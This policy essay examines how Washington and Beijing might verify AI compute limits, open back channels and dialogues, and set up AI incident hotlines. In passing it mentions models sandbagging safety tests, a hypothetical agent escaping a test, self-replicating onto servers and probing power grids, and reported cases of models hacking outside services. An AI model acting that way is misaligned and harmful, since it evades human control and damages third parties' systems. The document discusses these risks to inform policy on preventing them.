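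The development times apply only if somebody pays for the work, so they may not have shrunk much since 2024. Even then, engineers would have to show that the devices could withstand a determined government. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get around the chip-based methods until researchers make substantial progress.

None of these methods would show that a model is safe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with the 1987 missile treaty, whose inspectors could tell missiles apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable instrument can show in advance that an AI system will do harm. If a treaty required safety tests, inspectors might within a few years be able to confirm that a company had released the same model it tested. But the tests could still miss a dangerous ability, especially if the company or the model deliberately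 lowered the scores.

### How much computing could a country hide?

Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden data centers the weakest point of any limit on computing power. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. The cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those of a hospital or hotel, and an installation of 100 chips fits in a shipping container. One program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably find more, but a government could also hide a site better than the owners in that sample, who weren't trying to hide theirs.

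Whether this matters depends on where the treaty sets the limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and forbidding anyone to keep more than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 1,000 of them could exceed that limit in a month, and satellites might well miss them. Other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷, which 10,000 chips would take about eight years to reach and 100,000 chips more than nine months. A 100,000-chip site is difficult to conceal, though Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule it out.

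A high limit is therefore much easier to verify than a low one, but it allows much more dangerous development. It also becomes less useful every year as researchers learn to get the same abilities from less computing power. If the treaty lowers the limit to keep up, cheating becomes easier to hide. A cap on computing power would probably work best for gaining a few years.

### How a limit would end

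A government will find a limit easier to accept if it knows how the limit could end. Finke surveyed major treaties on subjects from nuclear arms to climate and found that none set specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Some had a fixed term, such as 15 years for the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms, but their exit rules mostly covered countries that wanted to leave early.

Finke proposes that an AI limit run for five years. An organization set up at the start would use that time to work out the conditions for safely raising the limit, taking into account loss of control, misuse and damage to society. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or end it.

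The conditions that are easiest to check are the least informative about how dangerous AI is. Everyone can see when five years have passed, but AI may be no safer by then. Progress in safety research is more relevant, but governments could argue about it indefinitely. Members could count accidents instead, but a country that wanted to keep its rival under the limit could cause some. With a fixed term, Beijing would at least know that a treaty would not hold it in second place permanently, and Washington would know that it could leave if the checks proved too weak.

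### The case against signing anything

*AI Dialogue with China* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favors free markets, supports talking to Beijing but opposes any binding limit. It argues that a country that complies with a treaty makes its plans around it. Applied to AI, that would mean companies cancel projects and researchers move to other work. If the other side then leaves or cheats, the complying country can't recover the lost time. The risk is greatest when cheating is hard to detect, and R Street thinks a lawful AI research program looks just like an unlawful one. The argument is especially strong for the United States, because the press, the courts and companies' own employees would help expose violations there, while China's government has much more control over all three.

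Better detection might not help either. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is skeptical of arms control, argues that Washington becomes so attached to the process that it avoids confronting violators and keeps complying long after they have stopped. The later history of the 1987 missile treaty gives this some support. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014 but did not withdraw until 2019. Chinese AI models are only months behind American ones, so a five-year delay would be disastrous.

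R Street's two historical examples are the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Under the naval treaty, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and began to build without limits. R Street argues that this left the other four with navies designed for rules Japan no longer followed.

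The treaty had drawbacks. It stopped the United States from adding to its fortifications in the Philippines and Guam, and it left countries free to compete in other weapons, as a cap on computing power would leave them free to compete in algorithms. But Japan had to give two years' notice before withdrawing, and battleships took years to build, so its rivals had time to respond. Coe and Vaynman add that spies could easily see large warships under construction, and that the great powers spent less on them for over a decade. American weakness at sea was also largely due to Congress, which waited until 1934 to authorize a fleet of the full size the treaties allowed.

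A country under a cap on AI training would keep its chips and could use them to run existing models. If the treaty collapsed, it could start a large training run within weeks, though it would take longer to recover the lost research. By contrast, a navy that had scrapped a battleship had to build another. R Street objects that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. Computing power is the closest equivalent. It is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, but tonnage was also an imperfect measure of naval power, as aircraft carriers soon showed.

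The Biological Weapons Convention is a stronger example for R Street. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programs in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and Moscow blamed the deaths on bad meat. The West learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The harm to those who complied was smaller than R Street implies, because the United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty. But an unverified ban on AI research could fail in the same way, since a small group can do the work in an ordinary building.

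AI research is hard to check, like biological weapons work, and R Street is probably right to oppose a binding limit on it until much better verification methods exist. The largest training runs are easier to check because, like battleships, they need huge sites and months of work. To answer the National Institute's objection, a treaty could allow either side to resume training immediately if the other blocks an inspection. A president would then not have to choose between ignoring a violation and abandoning the whole treaty.

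Supporters of arms control also reply that a limit can serve a country's interests. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) notes that governments have sought advantage as well as disarmament and stability, often in the same agreement, as the Nixon administration did in the 1972 treaty on missile defenses. Any treaty also has to be compared with having none. McNamara told colleagues that a test ban carried some risk but that the United States would face more without one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues make the same judgment about AI. They concede that their treaty would give up the American lead and might leak secrets, but they think the alternative could be human extinction. A reader who considers that danger remote will probably side with R Street.

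### How much has to exist before talks open

Governments have often opened talks before working out how to verify an agreement. In 1958, a joint finding that a nuclear test ban was feasible was enough to start negotiations, even though the scientists had left the hardest questions to the diplomats. The missile talks of the 1980s began without an inspection plan that both sides could accept, and the negotiators worked one out in the last two years. AI talks could likewise begin once both sides share a technical judgment that one particular limit can be checked. They would not need tamper-proof chips first, because engineers could develop those during the talks.

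Before a binding limit takes effect, each side needs verification methods that would catch a serious violation in time to respond. Each must also be willing to have those methods used on itself. Low-technology methods (a register of chips, inspectors, slow network links and interviews) might be enough to verify a high cap on training. By Scher and Thiergart's estimates, most of these could be ready within a year if both governments were willing to admit the inspectors. Verifying a low cap or a ban on research would require much more than these methods.

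The test-ban talks also show the risk of leaving the difficult part until later. Once the diplomats were arguing over three inspections or twenty, one side or the other used each new scientific finding to support its position. An AI conference of experts should therefore discuss who the inspectors would be, what they could see and who could send them, as well as whether the technology works. Neither government has publicly proposed such a conference. The two governments could start by building a small data center in each country for practice, where engineers from one side try to cheat and engineers from the other try to catch them. The centers would run only public models and contain no secrets, so neither government would have much to fear from the inspectors.

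## Back channels and unofficial dialogues

Governments often use secret emissaries or private experts to find out how the other side would respond to a proposal, such as a joint test of inspection methods, before making it officially.

A back channel is a secret line of communication between authorized representatives, used alongside or instead of the official one. A hotline is not a back channel, because both governments acknowledge that it exists. In quiet official diplomacy, outsiders know who is talking but not what they are saying, whereas even a country's own diplomats may not know about a back channel. Participants in unofficial (Track 2) dialogues may also meet in secret, but they can't commit their governments to anything.

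Unofficial or unauthorized contacts can become back channels. In 1985 South Africa's justice minister, Jacobus Coetsee, began meeting the imprisoned Nelson Mandela and told President P. W. Botha only later. The meetings became official secret talks once Botha authorized them.

### What secrecy buys and what it costs

Wanis-St. John (2006), in *Back-Channel Negotiation*, studied the Israeli-Palestinian talks of the 1990s, which nearly always ran in two channels, one official and one secret. Leaders entering such talks don't know how much political damage they will suffer for starting, how opponents will react, what the other side really wants or whether the talks will succeed. Secrecy helps with all of these. Leaders can explore a deal while keeping up a hostile public position, and opponents can't organize against talks they don't know about. Secret negotiators also tend to be close to their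 leaders, so they can depart from declared policy. If they fail, few people find out.

Two years of official talks in Washington, from which Israel had excluded the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), produced no agreement. In 1993 Israel and the PLO opened a secret channel near Oslo, and by August they had agreed on mutual recognition and a plan for further talks.

The people left out of the secret talks later caused trouble. The Israeli army had no part in the Oslo talks, and Hassan Asfour, a Palestinian negotiator, told Wanis-St. John that this led the army to take a harder line in the next round. The large delegations that had to work out the details did not always learn what the secret negotiators had agreed. Uri Savir, one of the Israelis at Oslo, admitted that secrecy had detached the negotiators from public opinion. Opposition grew on both sides, and an Israeli opponent of the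 peace process assassinated Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin in November 1995. The government elected the following year suspended and renegotiated the promised withdrawals.

Wanis-St. John concludes that back channels produce early breakthroughs and then diminishing returns, and advises leaders to use less secrecy as talks go on. Pruitt (2008) also warns of flimsy agreements that rest on too narrow a base or leave out major issues, but thinks leaders can avoid them by taking the time to build a broad coalition.

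It is hard to say how much of the damage secrecy caused, since the same opponents would have fought a deal negotiated in public. Back channels may also look more successful than they are, because the ones that fail quietly often stay secret.

### From Warsaw to Beijing, 1969 to 1971

The United States and the People's Republic of China had no diplomatic relations when Richard Nixon became president in January 1969. Their ambassadors had met 134 times since 1955, first in Geneva and then in Warsaw, and had mostly repeated their positions on Taiwan. That year, both governments had reason to do more. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their shared border in March, and Nixon wanted leverage over Moscow and help getting out of Vietnam.

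In August 1969 Nixon asked Pakistan's president, Yahya Khan, to help him exchange secret messages with Beijing, as the Daily Times recounts. Nixon also asked Romania's leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, for similar help. That December the American ambassador in Warsaw, Walter Stoessel, pursued Chinese diplomats out of a fashion show to suggest resuming the ambassadors' talks.

The ambassadors met twice in early 1970. The Americans offered to send an envoy to Beijing, and the Chinese said they would receive one. But the State Department wanted more progress on substance first. It also kept allies informed, and the White House feared leaks. China called off the next meeting in May, after American troops entered Cambodia. The two governments settled the rest through intermediaries.

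| Date | Message | What it settled |
|---|---|---|
| November–December 1970 | Yahya takes Nixon's offer of a high-level envoy to Beijing. Premier Zhou Enlai replies that an envoy may come to discuss American withdrawal from Taiwan. | China's top leaders want the visit |
| December 1970 | Washington answers that the talks must cover all the main issues, including Taiwan, and hints that it will reduce its forces there as tensions ease. | Taiwan will be on the agenda, but not alone |
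| January 1971 | Zhou sends word through Romania that Nixon would also be welcome. | The visit could lead to a summit |
| April 21, 1971 | Zhou repeats the invitation through Yahya and suggests Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, as a possible envoy. | The offer still stands after the American-backed invasion of Laos |
| May 10, 1971 | Nixon accepts, and asks that Kissinger come first, in secret. Each side may raise whatever concerns it most. | Who will go, and how to handle the agenda |
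| May 29, 1971 | Zhou agrees, though he says Taiwan must come first. | Secrecy and the rule on the agenda |
| June 1971 | The two sides agree on July 9. | The date |

Washington and Beijing never agreed on a subject for the secret talks that led to Nixon's 1972 visit to China. Zhou Enlai wanted to discuss Taiwan, while Nixon cared more about Vietnam and the Soviet Union, so they let each side raise whatever issues it chose. The same rule could let Beijing raise chip controls in AI talks without committing Washington to negotiate over them.

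The choice of messenger mattered too. Messages had reached Beijing before, but this one came from the president through another president whom China trusted. Zhou told Yahya that it was the first proposal to come from a head, through a head, to a head. According to Dawn's *Gastric diplomacy*, that phrase became the title of a book based on Yahya's file of 49 documents from the channel. The chapter *Negotiating peace in the shadows* lists establishing the authority of opposing leaders among the main uses of covert contact.

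Kissinger flew from Pakistan to Beijing on July 9, 1971, after his hosts announced that he had a stomach illness. The State Department's *South Asia Crisis, 1971* cites an American diplomat's recollection that almost nobody at the embassy except the ambassador knew the real purpose of his trip. Kissinger and Zhou agreed within two days that Nixon would visit China, and Nixon announced the visit on July 15.

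In their first meeting Kissinger also pledged that the United States would not support independence for Taiwan. Americans learned of the pledge from records released in 2002, which Dawn reported contradict Kissinger's memoirs. A private assurance like this can make a deal possible, but a later president may not feel bound by it or even know about it.

Washington had promised to coordinate its China policy with Japan, but gave Tokyo no proper warning of its rapprochement with Beijing. *Negotiating U.S.-Chinese Rapprochement* (Burr, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2002) counts this among the shocks that soured relations between the two allies for years. A secret AI deal could do similar harm, because Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan make chips or the machines that produce them, and Washington would need their help to track the world's supply.

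The worst harm occurred in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, where Yahya's army began a campaign of mass killing in March 1971. Nixon and Kissinger had several reasons for not pressing Yahya to stop, and one was to protect the channel.

The opening succeeded mainly because both governments wanted it. Chinese sources suggest that Beijing worked as hard as Washington to signal its interest, according to Burr and colleagues. The task was also fairly simple, since the messages only had to settle whether to meet, who would come and what each side could raise. Agreeing on a text was harder. During Kissinger's second visit, in October, he and Zhou spent nearly ten hours on seven drafts of a joint communiqué. Zhou rejected a version that glossed over disagreements, and in the final text each government stated its own position on the most disputed questions.

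### Speed and mistakes in the strategic arms talks

Kissinger used a back channel for technical bargaining as well. He began meeting the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in early 1969, before the strategic arms talks opened. By the start of 1971 the official delegations were stuck, because Moscow wanted to limit only missile defenses and Washington wanted to limit offensive missiles too. Kissinger and Dobrynin settled the dispute by May, when the two governments announced that they would work on a treaty limiting missile defenses, along with some limits on offensive weapons. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, learned about the secret talks only shortly before the announcement.

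Kissinger had carelessly told Dobrynin that the United States could accept a freeze on offensive missiles whether or not it covered those on submarines. The Pentagon wanted submarine missiles included, because the Soviet Union was building missile submarines quickly and the United States was building none. Kissinger had to reopen the question, and in April 1972 he went secretly to Moscow, where he accepted a Soviet ceiling of 950 missiles on 62 submarines, far more than the Soviet Union then had in service. Smith objected that the numbers were too high. Kissinger answered that the United States could not have built any new submarines during the five years of the freeze, so even a high ceiling constrained only the Soviet side.

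The mistake was recoverable, but an AI agreement would offer many chances to make similar ones. Suppose two emissaries agreed to cap the computing power used for "training". An engineer would ask whether the cap included power used to generate training data or to improve a model after its main training run. If the emissaries didn't know to ask, one government could follow their wording and still build a much stronger system. A back channel would therefore be better suited to deciding whether to discuss a cap than to writing one, unless each emissary brought an engineer.

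### Pugwash and the record of unofficial science

Unofficial meetings, by contrast, have plenty of expertise but no authority. The best-known example is the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in 1957. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits them with influencing the 1963 test ban, the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, the 1972 treaty on missile defenses and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

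In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a private Pugwash meeting in London suggested monitoring underground nuclear tests with sealed automatic stations, which would need no foreign staff. The idea reached Khrushchev, who wrote to Kennedy that December offering to accept a few such stations. But it did not resolve the dispute over inspections.

The same letter shows how informal contact can lead to misunderstanding. Khrushchev thought an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had privately told a Soviet official that two to four inspections a year would be enough, so he believed his offer of two or three met the American terms. Dean denied saying this. When Washington asked for more, Khrushchev felt the Americans had deceived him.

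The case for Pugwash's influence on missile defense is weaker. Its meetings gave officials ideas they could use once they wanted an agreement, but there is little evidence that they persuaded officials to seek one. American scientists argued at a 1964 meeting that defenses would speed up the arms race, and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty rested on that argument. But Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin still rejected it at the Glassboro summit in 1967, and the American missile defense program gave Soviet leaders a more pressing reason to change their minds. Soviet scientists needed official permission to attend Pugwash meetings, which limited what they could say but probably helped their reports reach the government.

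### Who is talking about AI

The closest AI equivalent to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started near Oxford in October 2023. Participants have since met in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, and their statements have become more specific. They proposed "red lines" in Beijing in March 2024 against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators or help build weapons of mass destruction. They called for research on verification in Venice that September, and warned in Shanghai in July 2025 that some systems already showed a tendency to undermine their creators' control.

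The London meeting, from April 17 to 19, 2026, focused on hacking and biological misuse. Its statement, published in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), predicted that small groups would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. It gave the United States and China a particular responsibility to coordinate. It also called for "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", in which governments and developers would agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and delayed release. This comes close to proposing a binding rule, though the statement does not say the compact should be a treaty.

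Scientists presented the Beijing and Shanghai statements to senior Chinese officials, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The same account mentions no comparable meeting with serving American officials, so the dialogues may have informed the Chinese government more than the American one. The Carnegie Endowment traces China's AI safety institute partly to Chinese experts who had taken part in international forums and signed statements about extreme risks. A search for ideas in joint US-China texts alone could easily miss this influence.

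The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua is narrower, dealing only with national security. Participants found that they were using the same terms to mean different things, so they published a joint glossary in August 2024. They also agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear launch decisions, and Brookings (2025) notes that Biden and Xi endorsed this in Lima. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who has taken part in unofficial talks on military AI, says in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that years of such talks made the Lima commitment possible.

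That claim is probably too strong, because the United States had adopted the principle by 2022 and the experts did not need to invent it. They may have helped Chinese officials see that it was not a trap, but both accounts come from organizers or participants, and no Chinese official has publicly confirmed either one.

Better evidence comes from outside AI. China cut off some military talks with the United States in 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, told NPR that the US government used unofficial dialogues to float ideas about how to resume the talks, including at what level and on what topics. Officials then negotiated the details, and the leaders agreed at Woodside to restart the talks. Beran's account is more convincing than an organizer's claim of influence because she was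 describing her own government's method.

Henry Kissinger tried to influence Xi and Biden directly. He met Xi in Beijing in July 2023, and that October he and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, published an essay urging the two presidents to discuss limits on AI. At their summit a month later, Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI. Kissinger's unusual access and the timing suggest he may have contributed, but officials were already preparing the summit, so it is unclear how much difference he made.

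Other meetings are smaller or less public. Scott Singer convenes talks between American and Chinese AI experts for Carnegie. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that another group met in Thailand in May 2024, at about the time of the official talks in Geneva. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023, but the meetings became public only when the Financial Times reported them the following January. More recently, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by American AI companies, served on a steering committee with the director of Shanghai AI Lab and scientists from Tsinghua. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists the committee's members, all of whom took part as individuals.

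In February 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association agreed on recommendations in the neighbouring field of preventing the misuse of biology. The recommendations, published as NTI and CACDA's *Joint Statement* (2026), go beyond individual signatures because the organizations themselves agreed to them.

Unofficial travel picked up before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes how three American policy researchers went to China about two weeks before the visit to argue that loss of control was a shared danger. Apart from the quiet official discussions that followed Mythos, no secret contacts on AI have come to light. That doesn't rule them out, since hardly anyone knew about Kissinger's 1971 trip to China until Nixon announced it.

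### What the AI dialogues lack

The American participants from AI companies are less senior than the Chinese ones. The founder of Zhipu (now Z.AI) signed the IDAIS statement in Beijing, and a co-founder of StepFun signed the one in Shanghai. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, was the only employee of a leading American laboratory to sign any of the first four statements. Seniority matters because only the head of a company can promise to delay a model, although a scientist can explain how to test one. American executives may stay away because of competition law, or because critics in Washington would accuse them of helping China.

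Military expertise in these dialogues comes mostly from retired officers such as Shanahan. They can speak more freely than serving officers, but they may not know what their armed forces are now building. If they do know, they can't discuss it. This matters more for talks on which military decisions must involve a human than for talks on criminal hacking.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who helps run the dialogue with Brookings, describes a gap between the companies and universities that understand frontier AI and the governments that have the authority to act. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, adds that American and Chinese researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and some may fear that taking part will make later travel harder. Xiao recommends meeting online or in third countries, as IDAIS did in Venice and London. But meeting in a third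 country doesn't help a researcher whose employer or government forbids the trip. The recommendation also leaves open what participants may share, since a detailed discussion of how a model fails its safety tests could reveal trade secrets or help an attacker.

Giving participants the authority to speak for their governments is harder, and too much authority would make the meetings less useful. David Edelman, who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that he values it partly because governments have "total deniability". Experts can suggest a compromise without anyone treating it as an offer. But if a Chinese professor says that Beijing might accept inspectors at a few data centers, the Americans can't tell whether this is a message from the government, a guess or a personal hope, and Khrushchev made a serious mistake over a similar question.

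Beran's method avoids some of this confusion because officials supply the question and then take the answers back into formal talks. The two governments could use it to define a "serious incident" by giving one of the existing groups a list of hypothetical accidents and asking which ones should trigger a warning. They could also tell each other that officials will read the answers.

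## Hotlines and parallel safety work as first steps

A list of hypothetical accidents would help little unless the two governments could also warn each other about real ones. A warning system is a confidence-building measure, a limited step that reduces misunderstanding without restricting capabilities. Other examples are advance notice of missile tests and regular meetings between two navies. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have published almost nothing about how it would work.

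People who want a binding agreement disagree about whether hotlines and parallel safety work help. Two suspicious governments may learn to deal with each other through these small steps, which would prepare them for limits. But the steps may also replace limits by giving leaders something to announce while the race continues.

### How an alert would travel

In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) proposed a hotline modelled on two US-Soviet agreements, the one that set up the 1963 hotline and the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971. The 1971 agreement requires each side to tell the other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and to give notice of some missile launches. Ruhl wanted the AI hotline to cover civilian and military systems, and suggested that governments might also announce major training runs in advance.

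Two years later, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Elmgren and Koh, 2026) provisionally recommended something narrower, a voluntary channel between civilian agencies. Elmgren and Koh work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank.

| | Ruhl | Elmgren and Koh | The two governments, in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents covered | Malfunctions and strange behavior in any country's civilian or military AI | Sudden events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response | "Serious" ones, with no definition |
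| Who talks | National leaders or armed forces | The State Department and CAISI; China's foreign ministry and internet regulator | No details |
| Content of the message | What happened and that nobody intended it | Technical facts, without blame or intelligence | No details |
| Duty to notify | Yes, under a signed agreement | None | No details |
| What follows | Leaders work together to contain the danger | A procedure that depends on which of three tiers the event falls into | No details |

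Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test in California, copies itself onto rented servers and starts probing the networks of Chinese power companies. Under Elmgren and Koh's plan, the developer would tell CAISI, the American testing body, whose engineers would judge whether the event was serious enough to report. The State Department would then send the alert to China's foreign ministry and internet regulator. The regulator's engineers could warn the power companies without asking senior politicians for permission.

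To be useful, the alert would have to include when the agent escaped, which servers it was using, how to recognize its traffic and what the developer had done to stop it. It would not need to include how the developer built the model. The most difficult item would be any unknown software flaw that the agent was exploiting. Chinese engineers would need to know about the flaw to repair it, but Chinese hackers could use the same information against American networks. The two governments would do better to decide how to handle such flaws before an emergency.

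Each step could fail. A company might delay reporting an embarrassing accident, and Elmgren and Koh admit that neither country has a mature system for collecting such reports. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that no agency in either country is clearly in charge of evaluating frontier models. Elmgren and Koh would also handle clear cases of state attack through other channels. That is sensible once the facts are known, but in the first hours Beijing may not be able to tell an attack from an accident.

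Three events from 2026 show how hard it is to choose a threshold. EconoTimes reported that in June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise, though OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached patients' records. In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that Bessent has described an incident in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic.

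Probably none of these would meet Elmgren and Koh's definition, because none required a large emergency response. But engineers in the other country would have learned something from all three. A channel reserved for disasters might also go unused for years and then fail when somebody needed it. To prevent this, Elmgren and Koh would have the two sides exchange routine information as well. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, go further, proposing a standing body to agree on definitions, set notification procedures and review each incident afterwards.

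A voluntary channel is easier to agree on, but if no alert comes, the other side can't tell whether an accident has happened. Under a duty to report within a fixed time, failing to send an alert after a known accident would be a breach. The 1971 US-Soviet agreement created a legal duty to notify without limiting any weapons, so notification may be the easiest subject for a first binding agreement on AI.

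The governments do not seem to have got that far. In an interview published on October 3, nine days after Trump and Xi met, Bessent said he planned to propose a notification process.

### The calls China did not take

The United States and China already have a crisis line between their presidents (set up in 1998), the Defense Telephone Link between their militaries (2008) and a hotline for cybercrime (2016). *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) found that China has often declined to use such lines when it mattered.

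After American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Jiang Zemin refused to take Bill Clinton's call for several days. When a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided in 2001, China's foreign ministry waited 12 hours before answering the American ambassador. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, over the Defense Telephone Link. American officials had thought the link existed for such events, but China refused the call, saying that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

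The link did work in the fall of 2020. Chinese commanders feared that Trump might attack before the presidential election. Unofficial contacts between the two countries alerted the Pentagon to this fear, and General Mark Milley, the top American officer, used the link to reassure the commanders.

Freeman and McFarland offer several explanations for China's behavior. Chinese leaders think hotlines encourage American forces to operate near China by making it safer, much as a seatbelt might encourage a driver to speed. Chinese strategists also write about crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain leverage. And officials in Beijing avoid talking to foreigners until the top leaders have decided on a response, which can take days.

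An AI channel avoids some of these objections. A call about an escaped AI agent would not concern naval patrols off China's coast, and Beijing would gain by hearing about the escape quickly. The 2020 case suggests that China will take a call when it fears what the Americans might be about to do. An accident with a Chinese model would be a harder test, because officials would have to volunteer embarrassing information before their leaders had decided what to say.

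Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run the channel, partly because China tends to cut military contacts first in a dispute. But the 1999 and 2001 calls went to civilians, so civilian control would not be enough by itself. Changing the format may help more. The Defense Telephone Link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and an AI agent could have spread around the world by then. Freeman and McFarland point to another of Ruhl's ideas, a text-based line on which a junior official can confirm receipt without giving a reply. That would suit a government whose officials can't speak freely, and the sender would at least know the warning had arrived.

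### What made the navies' agreement last

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, aimed their guns at each other and sometimes collided. The American destroyer Walker collided with two Soviet ships in two days in May 1967. Five years later the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required ships watching each other to stay far enough away to avoid a collision, and it banned mock attacks. Each side had to give notice of dangerous exercises, and naval attachés passed on complaints. Officers from both navies met every year to review what had gone wrong.

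Dangerous encounters became less common but did not stop. The navies kept meeting for talks after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, and the agreement remained in force after the Soviet Union dissolved.

The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement worked partly because both navies operated worldwide and could lose ships and sailors in the same kind of accident. Its rules covered actions that both crews could see, such as where a gun was pointed. Officers could raise complaints privately with people who understood ships, and neither side had to accept the other's reasons for being in an area. The agreement also did not limit the size or location of either fleet, so it threatened neither side's strategy. It would probably have failed if it had tried to settle which navies had a right to be in the Black Sea.

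The United States and China tried something similar in January 1998 with the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which set up regular meetings about safety at sea but no rules on how ships should behave. Chinese delegates often used the meetings to object to American surveillance near their coast. China's navy seldom sailed near America's coast at the time, so Beijing had less to gain from making such patrols safer. China cancelled the meetings after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, and they resumed in 2024. Godek and Elmgren still take the agreement as their model, and argue that such talks can last if the scope is narrow, the meetings are regular and both sides see some value in them. Of these conditions, the agreement's history best supports the need for both sides to see value in the talks.

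On this measure, AI falls between the two cases. Both countries have laboratories that could lose control of an agent and networks that it could damage. But an escaped agent may be visible only to the company that lost it, whereas both crews notice when their ships collide. Reviews of AI incidents would therefore depend more on each side's honesty than the navies' reviews did.

### Each country making its own AI safer

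Warnings help only after something has gone wrong. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel" to make accidents less likely without a treaty. Each country would test its models and regulate its companies for its own security, whatever the other did. Sheehan expects the most important decisions to be domestic.

The two governments would warn each other about new threats and share methods of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen or evading human control. American researchers have more experience with such tests, while China has more experience with regulation. China requires models to be registered and tested, and its experts from companies, universities and government write technical standards together. Sheehan thinks Americans could learn from this regulatory system without copying Chinese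 censorship. Unofficial dialogues could handle the less sensitive subjects.

Sheehan doesn't expect either side to trust the other's promises. But if Chinese officials say they are testing for a particular danger, an American engineer can ask how, and the answer will often show whether they have thought about it seriously. Without such conversations, each government is likely to assume the other is ignoring safety.

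Sheehan prefers this approach to a treaty because binding commitments "with real teeth" are probably out of reach for now, and because nobody yet knows how to keep more powerful AI safe. A treaty might therefore commit both governments to ineffective rules. Sheehan would welcome a binding agreement as a bonus, and concedes that parallel work may not be enough.

The main weakness of relying on parallel safety work is the assumption that self-interest will produce enough of it. Seeing each other's precautions might be enough to keep both governments careful in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would still gain by taking fewer precautions. Parallel work may therefore do most to prevent accidents that a government would want to prevent anyway, and least to slow a race.

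### How much to share about testing

A good test for a dangerous ability can also help someone build that ability. If American researchers gave China a set of problems that reveal whether a model can design a pathogen, a developer could train a model on those problems. Sheehan favors sharing techniques that add much more to safety than to capability, for example one that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. If an exchange looked too risky, officials would discuss their general approach to testing instead. The rule is sensible, but nobody can measure safety in percentages, so officials would have to rely on judgment.

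MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the US-China dialogue to remain an exchange of technical practices and not become a negotiation. They would limit it to shared technical risks, such as cyberattacks, AI help with weapons, and unreliable systems. They would send technical experts along with senior officials.

The most generous proposal comes from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington. Its *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) calls for both countries to publish their latest research on controlling AI and aligning it with human intentions. The Center thinks the United States might benefit from publishing some of this work even if China published nothing, because Chinese models would then be less likely to escape control. It would keep other American technology secret.

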